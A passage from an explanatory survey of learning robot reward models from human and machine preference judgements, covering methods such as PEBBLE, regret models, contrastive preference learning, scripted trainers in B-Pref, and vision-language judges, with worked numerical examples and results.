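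| Each model's probability that clip 1 wins | Uncertainty of the average | Average of the uncertainties | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 | 0 |

The models' average prediction is equally uncertain for the first two pairs. In the second pair, however, both models give each clip an even chance of being preferred, probably because the clips are equally good, so the trainer's answer would not help to choose between the models.

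Calculating the gain requires many plausible reward models, and training many large networks takes a lot of computation. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) train one network and then track the uncertainty in a few directions in which its weights can vary. They update that uncertainty after every answer and can draw as many reward models from it as they like. On standard control tasks, their method needed no more answers than four other ways of estimating uncertainty, and it ran much faster.

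### PEBBLE

In 2021 the main obstacle was still the number of questions people had to answer. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced that number with two additions to the training loop.

PEBBLE has the robot explore for 10,000 steps before the trainer compares any clips. A robot moves at random at the start of training, so the trainer would have little reason to prefer one clip of a twitching arm over another. During exploration, the robot receives an artificial reward, the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th most similar state it has visited. This reward is higher when the arm gets into positions unlike its earlier ones, so the first clips the trainer sees show visibly different behaviour.

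PEBBLE's second addition is relabelling. It stores every attempt and recalculates all the stored scores whenever the reward model changes. If the model once gave 0.8 to hovering beside the hoop and now gives 0.1, the policy learns from the 0.1, even for old attempts. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn from the latest attempts and then discard them, because old scores go out of date as the reward model changes, but this wastes most of the robot's experience.

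Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE mainly with a scripted trainer that used the task reward to answer comparisons. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE trained three simulated walking robots to perform as well as robots trained directly on that reward. The older method, with up to 2,100 answers, didn't match the results its own learning algorithm achieved when trained directly on the reward. PEBBLE also matched direct training on six simulated arm tasks.

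Some of the improvement may come from PEBBLE's more efficient learning algorithm. But when Lee and colleagues switched the additions on one at a time for a four-legged robot, relabelling made a large difference and exploration improved the result further. Choosing questions by uncertainty also helped that robot but made no difference for two simpler ones.

### Do people add up rewards?

The loop so far assumes that people compare clips by the reward collected within them. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. When every movement has a certain outcome,

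regret = V*(start) − (summed reward + V*(end)),

where V* is the total reward the robot would collect from that state onwards if it acted perfectly. The regret model uses the Bradley-Terry formula too, but replaces each clip's total reward with its regret, multiplied by −1.

Suppose the arm loses 1 point per step until the ball drops, and both clips start six steps from the hoop.

| | Two steps towards the hoop | Two steps away from it |
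|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −2 | −2 |
| V* at the start | −6 | −6 |
| V* at the end | −4 | −8 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The two clips have the same summed reward, so a model based on summed reward predicts a 50 per cent chance that the trainer prefers the first. A model based on regret predicts 98 per cent, which is surely closer to how a person would judge them.

The two models can also predict opposite preferences between two clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes the wall with a scrape. Only the scrape incurs a penalty within its clip, so the summed-reward model predicts a preference for the car that is about to crash.

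Regret is closely related to the advantage that COACH uses, but it compares an action with perfect behaviour instead of the robot's current behaviour. Under the regret model, a clip of a given movement should therefore have the same value however well the robot is performing at the time.

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. They explained the rewards as dollars, gave everyone practice, and removed the answers of people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50, 54 and 57 per cent for the answer a person actually gave. Regret therefore fits better than summed reward, but neither model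 predicts individual answers well.

Knox and colleagues used the answers to train the van. The regret and summed-reward models both led to nearly perfect driving when they had plenty of data, but the regret model succeeded more often when they had little. Summed reward had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers specifically to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model made the van drive worse than if it had moved at random.

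The regret model may suit a robot arm less well than a grid, though, because it assumes that the trainer recognises the best behaviour when she sees it. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less true of people with less expertise. It is easy to see that a van on a grid is driving away from its destination, but much harder to see whether an arm with seven joints took the best route round an obstacle.

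*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods that assume people add up rewards have worked so well, even if people don't add them up. If people judge by regret, the network meant to learn the reward instead learns each action's advantage relative to perfect behaviour. This is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. A robot that maximises the total of these scores still behaves perfectly, because the highest possible total is 0 and only the best actions achieve it. It could also do this without looking ahead, by taking the action with the highest score in each state, as TAMER does with predicted praise.

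But learned scores are never exact. If the best actions score +0.1 instead of 0, a robot that adds up the scores can collect 0.1 per step by going round in circles, so it again learns to stall.

### Memorable moments

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, question two other assumptions, that the reward for a step depends only on the state and action at that step, and that every step counts equally. A person watching a video remembers what happened earlier. If the arm squeezed a soft ball too hard a second ago, she may think less of the throw that follows, even if the current state contains no trace of the squeeze. People are also especially sensitive to striking moments. Kim and colleagues therefore replace the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula:

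P(1 preferred to 0) = exp(Σₜ wₜ¹ r̂ₜ¹) / (exp(Σₜ wₜ¹ r̂ₜ¹) + exp(Σₜ wₜ⁰ r̂ₜ⁰)).

The superscripts identify the segments. The reward r̂ₜ depends on everything in the segment up to step t. The weight wₜ measures how much that step matters and depends on the whole segment. If each reward depends only on the current step and every weight is 1, the model becomes the standard one. The network is a transformer, the design used in today's language models, and it learns the rewards and weights together from the trainer's answers.

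Suppose that in one clip the arm makes three good movements and then drops the ball on the floor, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −2, and in the other it does nothing and scores 0 throughout. The rewards sum to 1 for the first clip and 0 for the second, so the standard model predicts that the trainer prefers the first with probability 0.73. With weights of 0.1 for each good movement and 0.7 for the drop, the first clip's weighted sum is −1.1 and the probability falls to 0.25.

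Kim and colleagues use the weights only to explain the trainer's answers, and they train the policy on the unweighted rewards r̂ₜ. In this example, the robot would still score higher for the clip that the trainer probably disliked. The formula allows this, but with human labels the method clearly beat the standard model in simulated mazes and did slightly better on average in simulated arm tasks.

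### Training the policy without a reward model

If people's answers reflect regret, they already contain information about which actions are best, and learning a reward first is a detour. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove it. They start from a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the policy for staying somewhat random as well as for doing the task. In that setting the advantage of an action under the best policy π* is

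A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a | s),

where α sets how much randomness is worth. The better an action is, the more often the best policy takes it. Hejna and colleagues put the right-hand side into the regret model in place of the advantage, so the score of a segment becomes

Σₜ γᵗ α ln π(aₜ | sₜ),

the discounted sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the recorded actions. The Bradley-Terry loss can then train the policy directly.

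For example, two clips might contain two actions each, with α and γ both set to 1. The current policy gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to the actions in the preferred clip, and 0.3 and 0.2 to those in the other. Exponentiating the sums of the log probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The predicted probability of the trainer's answer is therefore 0.20 / 0.26, or 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones, without estimating future reward.

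This also fixes the problem of the added constant. A reward model can raise all its scores at once, but a policy can't make every action more likely, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

When answers are scarce, the method can produce a policy that fits all of them but still gives high probability to actions that appear in none of the clips, because the loss compares only actions that do appear. Hejna and colleagues discourage this by giving the rejected clip less weight in the loss, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour. They also first train the policy to imitate the recordings, which helped in some cases and hurt in others.

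Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. A scripted trainer judged segments of these recordings by regret, exactly as the method assumes. When the trainer compared every segment with every other, contrastive preference learning beat a method with a reward model on five of the six tasks. From camera images, it did better on four tasks and tied on one, with less than a quarter as many network parameters and in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5. Results were mixed on four sets of human answers about simulated walking robots, where it did clearly better on one set and clearly worse on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who gave the answers in the set where it did worse was following a fixed rule.

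Direct preference optimization, a common way to train language models on human preferences, is a special case of the same method in which each segment is a single action and both segments start from the same state.

### What current work uses

The Bradley-Terry formula remains widely used, but researchers now disagree about what to put into it. Zhou and Biyik still use summed rewards. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) train real arms and ask people separate questions about qualities such as speed and care. They add up scores that each depend on everything the robot has done so far, which is close to Preference Transformer without the weights. They also show people whole attempts instead of short clips, because two clips may come from different stages of a task and be hard to compare.

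Torne and colleagues keep the reward model but drop the usual trial-and-error step, which takes too many attempts on a physical arm. Their policy learns to imitate recorded attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's scores as an extra input. When the arm is in use, they set that input to high scores, and the policy produces the kind of behaviour that scored highly in the recordings.

Other methods do without the reward model. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) argues that reward models and reinforcement learning make preference learning hard to scale up in robotics, and proposes direct methods instead. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (2025), Luu, Lee and colleagues use contrastive preference learning with a machine judge that is shown three frames from each segment. On four simulated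 arm tasks, their policies averaged 70 per cent success, against 62 per cent for an earlier method that trained a reward model on a machine judge's answers. Contrastive preference learning reached 78 per cent with a scripted trainer's answers, so the machine judge's mistakes still lowered the success rate.

Some researchers working with real robot arms now infer preferences from the trainer's interventions instead of asking separate questions. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats each intervention as a sign of what the trainer prefers. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) pair the trainer's corrective action with the action the policy would have taken in the same state, and count the trainer's action as preferred.

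Liu and colleagues found log-probabilities unsuitable for training on these pairs. Suppose the policy's sideways movements average 2 centimetres and the trainer's correction is 2.5. If the movements have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the log-probability of the correction is 0.125 below that of the average movement. As the policy's movements become more consistent and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, the gap grows to 12.5, a hundred times larger for the same two actions. This makes training unstable as the robot improves. They instead use the plain distance between actions, pulling the policy's average action towards the trainer's and pushing it away from the rejected one.

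## Tests in which a program stands in for the trainer

Even a small experiment on preference learning could take a human trainer hundreds of hours. In the *B-Pref* benchmark, Lee and colleagues allowed 10,000 or 20,000 comparisons per training run on simulated arm tasks. At four seconds per answer, the pace of Christiano and colleagues' trainers, 10,000 comparisons would take 11 hours. Testing one algorithm on one task, with ten runs for each of six kinds of trainer, would take about 670 hours.

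A scripted trainer answers immediately. Researchers also know the right answer to every question, so they can introduce errors of a chosen kind and amount and see how these affect the robot.

### A scripted trainer with human flaws

The usual scripted trainer before 2021 always picked the segment with the larger total reward. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic and wrote one with five adjustable settings. Given two segments, it does the following:

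1. It adds up the task reward in each segment. If even the better total is below a threshold, it skips the question, as a person might when neither clip shows anything useful.
2. If the two totals differ by less than another threshold, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it adds up the rewards again with a fading memory, so that a reward k steps before the end of the clip counts for γᵏ of its value. It then picks segment 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(M₁ − M₂))), where M₁ and M₂ are the faded totals. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with an extra number β, which sets how rational the trainer is. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the larger total always wins.
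4. With probability ε it reverses its answer, like a person who presses the wrong key.

Suppose each segment lasts ten steps. The arm earns 3 points at the first step of segment 1, 2 points at the last step of segment 2, and nothing at any other step. On a plain sum, segment 1 scores higher, by 3 to 2. If fading memory multiplies earlier points by 0.9 at each later step, the 3 points count for only 3 × 0.9⁹ = 1.16 by the end of the segment, and segment 2 scores higher, by 2 to 1.16.

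The experiments used six trainers. One was perfect and each of the others had a single setting changed:

| Trainer | Setting changed | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | none | Always segment 1 |
| Noisy | β = 1 | Segment 1 in 73% of cases |
| Careless | ε = 0.1 | Segment 1 in 90% of cases |
| Forgetful | γ = 0.9 | Always segment 2 |
| Skipping | skip threshold above 0 | None if the threshold is above 3 points |
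| Tying | tie threshold above 0 | A tie if the threshold is above 1 point |

The same setting can have different effects in different tasks. The forgetful trainer gave the first step of a clip 8 per cent of its value in the arm tasks, where clips lasted 25 steps, but only 0.6 per cent in the walking tasks, where clips lasted 50. The noisy trainer's choices depend on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplied every reward in the example by ten, the gap would grow from 1 point to 10 and the trainer would almost never choose segment 2.

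Lee and colleagues dealt with the scale problem for skips and ties by setting both thresholds at a tenth of what the robot currently earns, on average, over the length of a clip. If the robot earns 1,000 points in a 500-step attempt, a 25-step clip is worth 50 points on average and both thresholds are 5. The thresholds rise as the robot improves, so the trainer becomes more demanding.

### What wrong answers did to the robot

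The benchmark has two simulated walking robots, one with two legs and one with four, and two arm tasks from Meta-world, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. The arm presses a button in one task and sweeps an object into a hole in the other. The programs received exact positions instead of camera images, and the task rewards gave credit at every step. Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. They divided each walking score by the score the same learning algorithm achieved with the true reward, and measured the arm tasks by success rate.

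PEBBLE did better in most cases, and by the widest margin on the arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well when the trainer's answers were correct, but often did badly with the noisy and careless trainers. The careless trainer reversed only one answer in ten, so a method that does very well with a perfect trainer can still do badly when a few answers are wrong.

On the four-legged robot, training with skips or ties worked better than training with perfect answers, probably because the perfect trainer has to choose even when two clips are worth 50.1 and 50.0 points. That choice is correct, but it trains the reward model to separate two practically equal clips, while a tie trains it to score them about the same.

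The same robot learned best from questions about the pairs the program was least certain of, even though the trainer that could declare ties rated more of those pairs equal. Asking more of the questions early or late in training made little difference.

Christiano and colleagues guard against wrong answers by treating every answer as possibly random. Lee and colleagues tested this method with the careless trainer on the two-legged robot, using 500 comparisons, and it hardly helped.

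They also acknowledge that none of these flaws alone may match how people behave. The careless trainer is the least convincing because it is as likely to err when one clip shows a success and the other a collision as when the clips are nearly identical, whereas a person would presumably make most mistakes on the close calls. Researchers can combine the flaws in one trainer, but they would still need human answers to know how much of each to include.

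### Back to the perfect trainer

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained robots online with a scripted trainer that never makes mistakes. To study the problem of having too few answers, it allowed only 100 comparisons for pressing a button or opening a window, and 4,000 for sweeping an object into a hole.

With so few answers, a reward model becomes overconfident. If the trainer prefers segment 1, the loss −ln(p) keeps shrinking as the gap between the two predicted totals grows, so training keeps widening the gap. STAR instead trains the model towards a probability slightly below 1. With a target of 0.95, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and rises if the gap widens further.

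A target of 0.95 gave little protection in *B-Pref*, but it appears to work here. Without it, success at opening the window fell from 65 to 50 per cent. The two results are compatible if the technique helps when answers are scarce but does little about wrong ones. Bai and colleagues' finding that tasks with fewer answers benefited from a lower target fits this explanation.

STAR's other change addresses the program's tendency to overestimate future reward for actions the robot has rarely tried. STAR computes a second, cautious estimate from recorded actions only and keeps the policy close to the actions that score highest on it. On a simulated running robot, two earlier methods overestimated future reward by 25 and 32 per cent, and STAR by 7 per cent. With both changes removed, the arm opened the window in only 10 per cent of attempts.

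Across the three Meta-world tasks, STAR matched a standard algorithm trained on the true reward. The best earlier method reached 61 per cent of that level, and PEBBLE reached 36 per cent.

STAR's advantage disappeared when Bai and colleagues used human answers that Kim and colleagues had collected for recordings of a simulated arm lifting a block or moving a can. STAR succeeded in 77.0 per cent of attempts on average, an older method in 79.3 per cent, and a plain reward model in 72.8 per cent. An algorithm given the true reward managed 78.6 per cent, so the methods had little room to differ. The human answers may not be the cause, because the tasks and the competing methods also changed, and the robot learned from recordings instead of practising. But STAR's large improvement on arm tasks appeared only in tests where the judge was a program that is always right.

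People also trained simulated robots directly with STAR. With 50 answers each, they taught a hopping robot to do a backflip and a running robot to prowl. None of these robots was an arm.

### Asking a model to compare

Scripted trainers need a task reward, and they are also inflexible. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *PrefCLM* that a fixed reward cannot adapt to what a particular user wants and usually scores one moment at a time, so it misses qualities of a whole movement such as smoothness.

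One alternative is to have several language models each write a small program that scores a whole segment, then combine the scores according to how decisive each program is. Suppose one program scores two segments 3 and 1, and another scores them 2 and 3. A vote would be tied. If each program can be at most 20 per cent undecided, the combination rule gives 63 per cent belief to the first segment, 34 per cent to the second and 3 per cent to neither, because the first program's scores differ by more. On standard simulated tasks, robots trained this way did about as well as robots trained by scripted trainers written by experts, or better.

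These scoring programs still need exact positions, which are available in a simulator but not on a real table. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, can work from a camera. Luu and colleagues used Google's Gemini as the judge, giving it three frames from each segment and a short description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer". They first prompt Gemini to describe and compare the two segments, then include that analysis in a second prompt and have it choose one or declare a tie.

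Three frames can miss how the arm moved between them. In *VARP*, Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) show the model only the last picture of each attempt, with the gripper's path drawn on it as a line that darkens from start to finish. Two attempts that end with the drawer half open would look identical without the lines, which show that the arm went straight to the handle in one attempt and wandered in the other.

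Training on pairs that a machine judge calls equal seems to lower success. Gemini called 36 per cent of the pairs equal in a task where the arm slides a plate, and dropping those pairs raised success from 51 to 56 per cent. The other three tasks improved by one to four points, which is less than the variation between runs, but all four changes are in the opposite direction to the result on the four-legged robot. The scripted trainer declared a tie only when the rewards were close, whereas Gemini may have declared one because it couldn't tell from three frames which attempt was better.

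### Asking a model for a score

Other machine judges watch a video and estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. A single attempt is then enough, with nothing to compare it to. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, use a five-point scale:

- 1: no change that serves the goal
- 2: a small but insufficient change
- 3: good progress, but with major requirements unmet
- 4: correct except for one minor requirement
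- 5: everything done

They chose the scale after a simulated test in which judges trained to estimate progress produced much better policies than judges trained to detect only whether the robot had succeeded.

A model needs examples of failure to learn this scale, but public collections of robot videos contain mostly successes. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore turned successes into failures by changing the instruction paired with a video. A video of an arm putting a pepper in a pot gets a 5 for that task, a partial score for "place pepper in the shelf" and a 1 for "clean the pot". They also cut videos short so that the arm appears to stop halfway. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

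In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) combine scores with comparisons. They trained their judge on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. In a successful recording, each frame's target score is the fraction of the video that has played, so a frame halfway through gets 0.5. This rule is crude, because a demonstrator who hesitates for ten seconds still appears to be making progress. It also gives no target for a failed attempt, in which progress may rise and fall.

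Comparisons fill that gap without new human labels. The training program treats a successful attempt as better than a failed one at the same task, a video matching the instruction as better than one of another task, and a video played forwards as better than the same video with a stretch reversed. People made some of these judgements earlier, when they sorted recordings into successes and failures, but nobody had to watch the pairs.

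A robot can make high progress on a task and still fail. An arm that pushes a misaligned plug towards a socket appears to advance but may jam it, while pulling back to realign looks like a setback but improves the chance of success. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains one judge to give one number for the progress so far and another for the risk that the attempt will eventually fail if the robot carries out its proposed movement.

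At each decision, the robot's reward is the change in estimated progress, minus an amount proportional to the risk and a small time penalty. At the end, it receives a larger reward if it actually succeeded or a larger penalty if it failed. The robot cannot increase its reward by stalling, because it is rewarded only for changes in progress.

### How well the judges agree, and with what

Most published accuracy figures for machine judges do not measure agreement with people:

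| Judge | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, three frames per segment (Luu and colleagues) | Answers computed from the simulator, four arm tasks | 69–81% of answers |
| ChatGPT, final picture and path (Singh and colleagues) | The simulator's reward, for attempts with nearly identical endings | 84%, or 68% without the path |
| RoboReward, larger model (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues) | Scores from human evaluators, 1,000 attempts by real arms | Wrong by 0.77 points on average, on the five-point scale |
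| Robometer (Liang and colleagues) | Failed, suboptimal and successful attempts, from 976 new recordings | Rank correlation 0.64 |
| FIERCE (Tan and colleagues) | Attempts of different quality, on unfamiliar data | Rank correlation 0.66 |

A rank correlation of 0.64 means that the judge put about 82 per cent of pairs in the right order, if it gave no equal scores. When Liang and colleagues trained the same judge on progress alone, the correlation was 0.31, or about 65 per cent of pairs. Adding comparisons raised the correlation to 0.54, and adding failed recordings as well raised it to 0.64.

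Only the RoboReward figure compares a judge with scores that people gave independently. It is hard to interpret without knowing how much two people would differ on the same videos. On the full RoboReward test of 2,831 episodes, the larger model's average error was 0.67 points. But for most of those episodes, software proposed the score and a person only confirmed it. The researchers discarded the examples that the person did not confirm, which probably included some of the ambiguous ones.

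That test covered 22 models, mostly general-purpose ones from 2025, so current models may do better. No model was reliable on every collection of videos. GPT-5 was off by about 0.3 points on some collections and by more than 1.3 on another.

Agreement with a simulator's reward can also overstate or understate how well a judge matches human preferences. The sketched path is useful partly because it shows whether a movement was safe and direct. If the reward does not account for safety, a judge that prefers the safer path scores lower for giving the answer most people would give.

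The percentage of correct answers is also not enough to predict how much the mistakes will matter. Gemini answered about 70 per cent of questions correctly on three of Luu and colleagues' tasks. In drawer opening, the resulting policy succeeded almost as often as one trained on perfect answers, 85 per cent against 87. The gap was much larger for sweeping, at 66 per cent against 84, and for door opening, at 71 against 85. The damage presumably depends on which questions the judge gets wrong. A mistake about two equally clumsy attempts does little harm, but a judge that regularly mistakes near misses for successes trains the robot to repeat them.

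### Machine judges and real arms

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a person and a machine judge. They started with a real arm that could barely do two tasks, and let it practise with rewards from one of three sources. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
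| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person reported only whether each attempt had succeeded, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. Her feedback still produced the best policies, so accuracy seems to have mattered more than detail. With 20 trials, chance could explain her lead over RoboReward on either task, but it is unlikely to explain RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the first. Gemini had also been less accurate on the video test, with an average error of 0.91 points against RoboReward's 0.67. In simulation, too, more accurate judges led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

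A reward model that works in one laboratory can fail in another. Liang and colleagues used the smaller RoboReward model and their own Robometer to improve a pretrained policy on a different arm. On a one-stage task, success rose from 20 per cent to 85 per cent with Robometer and to 55 per cent with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer and stayed at 20 per cent with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the full score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake.

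*FIERCE* used its judge to train a real arm to put a peg in a hole and to stack cups, with 300 practice attempts for each task. The policies succeeded 91 and 93 per cent of the time, respectively, compared with 82 and 88 per cent without the penalty for risk, and 80 and 86 per cent with Robometer's scores. Tan and colleagues caution that they trained only once under each condition, so some of the difference could be luck. Their method also needs something other than the judge to verify whether each attempt succeeded, as the judge only adds guidance between the start and the end.

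In a smaller test by Luu and colleagues, a real robot arm learned to pick up a banana and open a drawer from 100 recordings and 1,000 comparisons made by Gemini. Their method did better than three others that used machine judges, with ten trials each.

All these judges rely mainly on visual information. Liang and colleagues note that theirs cannot measure contact forces or grip firmness, so it may not detect a failing grasp until the object visibly slips. A person watching the same video has the same limitation, but someone beside the arm may hear the gripper strain.

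### When a substitute is worth having

On a real arm, a machine judge may save less human work than it seems. Each RoboReward training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so a run could have as few as 86 attempts. After each attempt, someone had to put the monkey back or close the drawer, and that person could also have judged the attempt by pressing a key. Robometer's training runs also needed a person to reset the scene.

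Substitute programs save far more human work when a method needs thousands of answers about recordings. Gemini took about ten hours to make 10,000 comparisons, hardly faster than a person, but it could run overnight without breaks.

When testing algorithms, an experimenter can control what share of a scripted trainer's answers is wrong, which she cannot do with people or machine judges. She can test whether a method learns from correct answers, and how quickly its performance deteriorates when 5, 10 or 20 per cent of them are wrong.

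These tests cannot establish whether people's answers are mostly correct with some random noise. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as the answers accumulate. But if a trainer dislikes fast movements and the task reward favours them, more answers will only teach the robot her dislike more precisely. A benchmark would count this as a failure because it uses the reward as the standard of correctness, but the reward may be wrong if she is the one who has to live with the robot.

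## Human and scripted labels compared on the same simulated tasks

Researchers can measure how much the source of the labels matters by having a person and a program judge the same clips, then recording their answers as labels. They keep the simulated robot, the task and the learning algorithm the same, so if the trained policies differ by more than chance would explain, the labels are the cause.

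Human labels usually produce slightly lower scores than scripted labels, but they produced much lower scores on some tasks and much higher scores on others. The scoring also favours scripted labels.

### The first comparisons

Christiano and colleagues compared human and scripted labels on eight simulated robotics tasks. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and answered 700 questions about it. A scripted trainer answered 350, 700 or 1,400 questions per task, always choosing the clip with the higher task reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful.

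The exception was a four-legged robot learning to walk, which did clearly better with human answers. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guidance helped more than the task reward's bonus for staying upright.

A reward can measure success correctly and still be a poor guide to achieving it. This may help explain how people could beat a program whose answers came from the same reward that measured the result. With 1,400 scripted answers, Christiano and colleagues got slightly better results than by training on the task reward directly. They attributed this to the learned reward being better shaped, meaning that it rises more steadily as the robot gets closer to succeeding.

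*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used preference labels from contractors and a scripted trainer on nine video games. The contractors, who had no experience of reinforcement learning, compared clips of about 1.7 seconds and were told to consider only the outcome they could see. Judged by the game's score, 5 to 10 per cent of their answers were wrong, meaning that they favoured the clip with fewer points.

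The careless trainer in *B-Pref* makes mistakes about as often, but only at random, whereas a person may have a reason for contradicting the score. She might prefer a player who is well placed to score over one who has just scored by luck. She can also answer some questions the program can't. In games with sparse rewards, Christiano and colleagues found that it was fairly common for neither clip to contain any points. Their scripted trainer then declared a tie, though a person can often still see who is playing better.

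### Experts as trainers

To test Preference Transformer, Kim and colleagues labelled clips themselves because they expected crowd workers' answers to be noisy. They watched three-second clips from existing recordings and answered between 100 and 1,000 questions for each set of recordings. Labelling for the arm tasks took ten minutes at most. A scripted trainer labelled clips from the same recordings, and the robot learned from the recordings without practising the tasks.

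The table gives results for three reward models, with scripted labels first and human labels second. Results for the arm tasks are success rates in per cent. Those for the other tasks are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100.

| Reward model | Mazes | Hopping and walking | Arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, scoring each step separately | 26 → 20 | 80 → 62 | 77 → 73 |
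| Network with memory of earlier steps | 39 → 24 | 86 → 71 | 73 → 69 |
| Preference Transformer | 50 → 49 | 80 → 84 | 78 → 75 |

The two simpler models did worse with human labels in every group, even on the easy hopping and walking tasks. Using scripted labels to choose a method can lead to a different choice than using human labels. On hopping and walking, the network with memory did better than Preference Transformer with scripted labels, but much worse with human labels.

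The losses were uneven across tasks. In hopping and walking, the simpler models' whole loss came from the hopping robot, where results also varied enormously between runs. Their results on the walking robot hardly changed. On the arm, most of their loss came from one of the four sets of recordings, in which six operators of varying skill moved a can to a bin. With human labels instead of scripted ones, the success rate on this set fell from 59 to 48 per cent for the plain network and from 54 to 31 per cent for the network with memory. The average across the other three sets changed by less than two and a half points for each of the three models.

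Kim and colleagues also compared the answers directly and found that people and the program disagreed at "quite high" rates on all tasks. In the mazes, for example, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal. The program picks the clip in which the robot is nearer to the goal, even if it is heading the wrong way, while a person sees the robot's direction and picks the other clip. In another pair, the nearer robot has flipped over and can't walk, but the program still picks that clip. With the two-legged walker, the program doesn't take into account that the robot is about to fall.

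But written instructions partly guided the trainers' judgements. Trainers were told to mark down a robot that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, no matter how close it was. For the arm, they were to prefer the clip in which the gripper had caught the object and, if that didn't settle it, the clip in which the object had moved further. A programmer could script much of this, so some of the disagreement between the human and scripted labels is between the rules in the instructions and the rule in the task reward.

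### A hundred paid workers

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid about 100 crowdworkers, a group Kim and colleagues had avoided. The workers were aged 18 to 45 and came from a range of professions, and none had done research in robotics or reinforcement learning. Each received a description of the task, criteria for judging it, and five worked examples with an expert's explanation.

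They also discarded labels that fell below a set accuracy on questions experts had already answered. They checked other labels as the work went on and rewrote the instructions where people had misunderstood. On a simulated driving task, a left turn across traffic, the examples and the filter each raised accuracy, and the final labels agreed with the experts' 98 per cent of the time. This filter removes careless workers, but it also removes anyone who disagrees with the researchers about what good driving is, so the results apply to a crowd that has learned to answer as the researchers would.

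The tasks closest to manipulation used a simulated robot hand that twirls a pen, opens a door or swings a hammer. Yuan and colleagues trained it from recordings with three standard algorithms. Again the first number is for scripted labels and the second for human ones, on the same scale from random to expert:

| Learning algorithm | Task reward itself | Plain network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
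| Implicit Q-learning | 59.4 | 53.5 → 49.3 | 55.4 → 54.1 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 2.1 | 42.4 → 40.2 | 41.6 → 42.2 |
| TD3+BC | 14.2 | 2.6 → 1.8 | 5.4 → 5.6 |

Switching between human and scripted labels changed the average by about four points at most, while switching algorithms could change it by almost 50. Conservative Q-learning did far better with either kind of label than with the task reward, which suggests that something other than reward quality was limiting its performance.

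The only sizeable gap between human and scripted labels appeared with implicit Q-learning and the plain network, and almost all of it came from one set of recordings, an expert policy's recordings of hammering. The score on that set was 127 with scripted labels and 91 with human ones. With the transformer, the score with human labels was less than a point lower. Four of the nine sets couldn't have shown much difference, because with implicit Q-learning the hand scored below 7 on them whichever labels or reward it learned from. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

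Outside manipulation, labels from the crowd sometimes led to much better results than scripted ones. They produced higher scores in all five Atari games that Yuan and colleagues tried, though the difference was tiny in three. In Breakout, the average score was 33.5 with human labels and 3.0 with scripted ones. In the left-turn task, the simulated car succeeded 70 per cent of the time with human labels, 52 per cent with scripted ones and 53 per cent with the task reward, which the researchers had carefully built from eight factors. Their explanation is that scripted labels are shortsighted, whereas people consider the whole situation.

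### Ten answers per task

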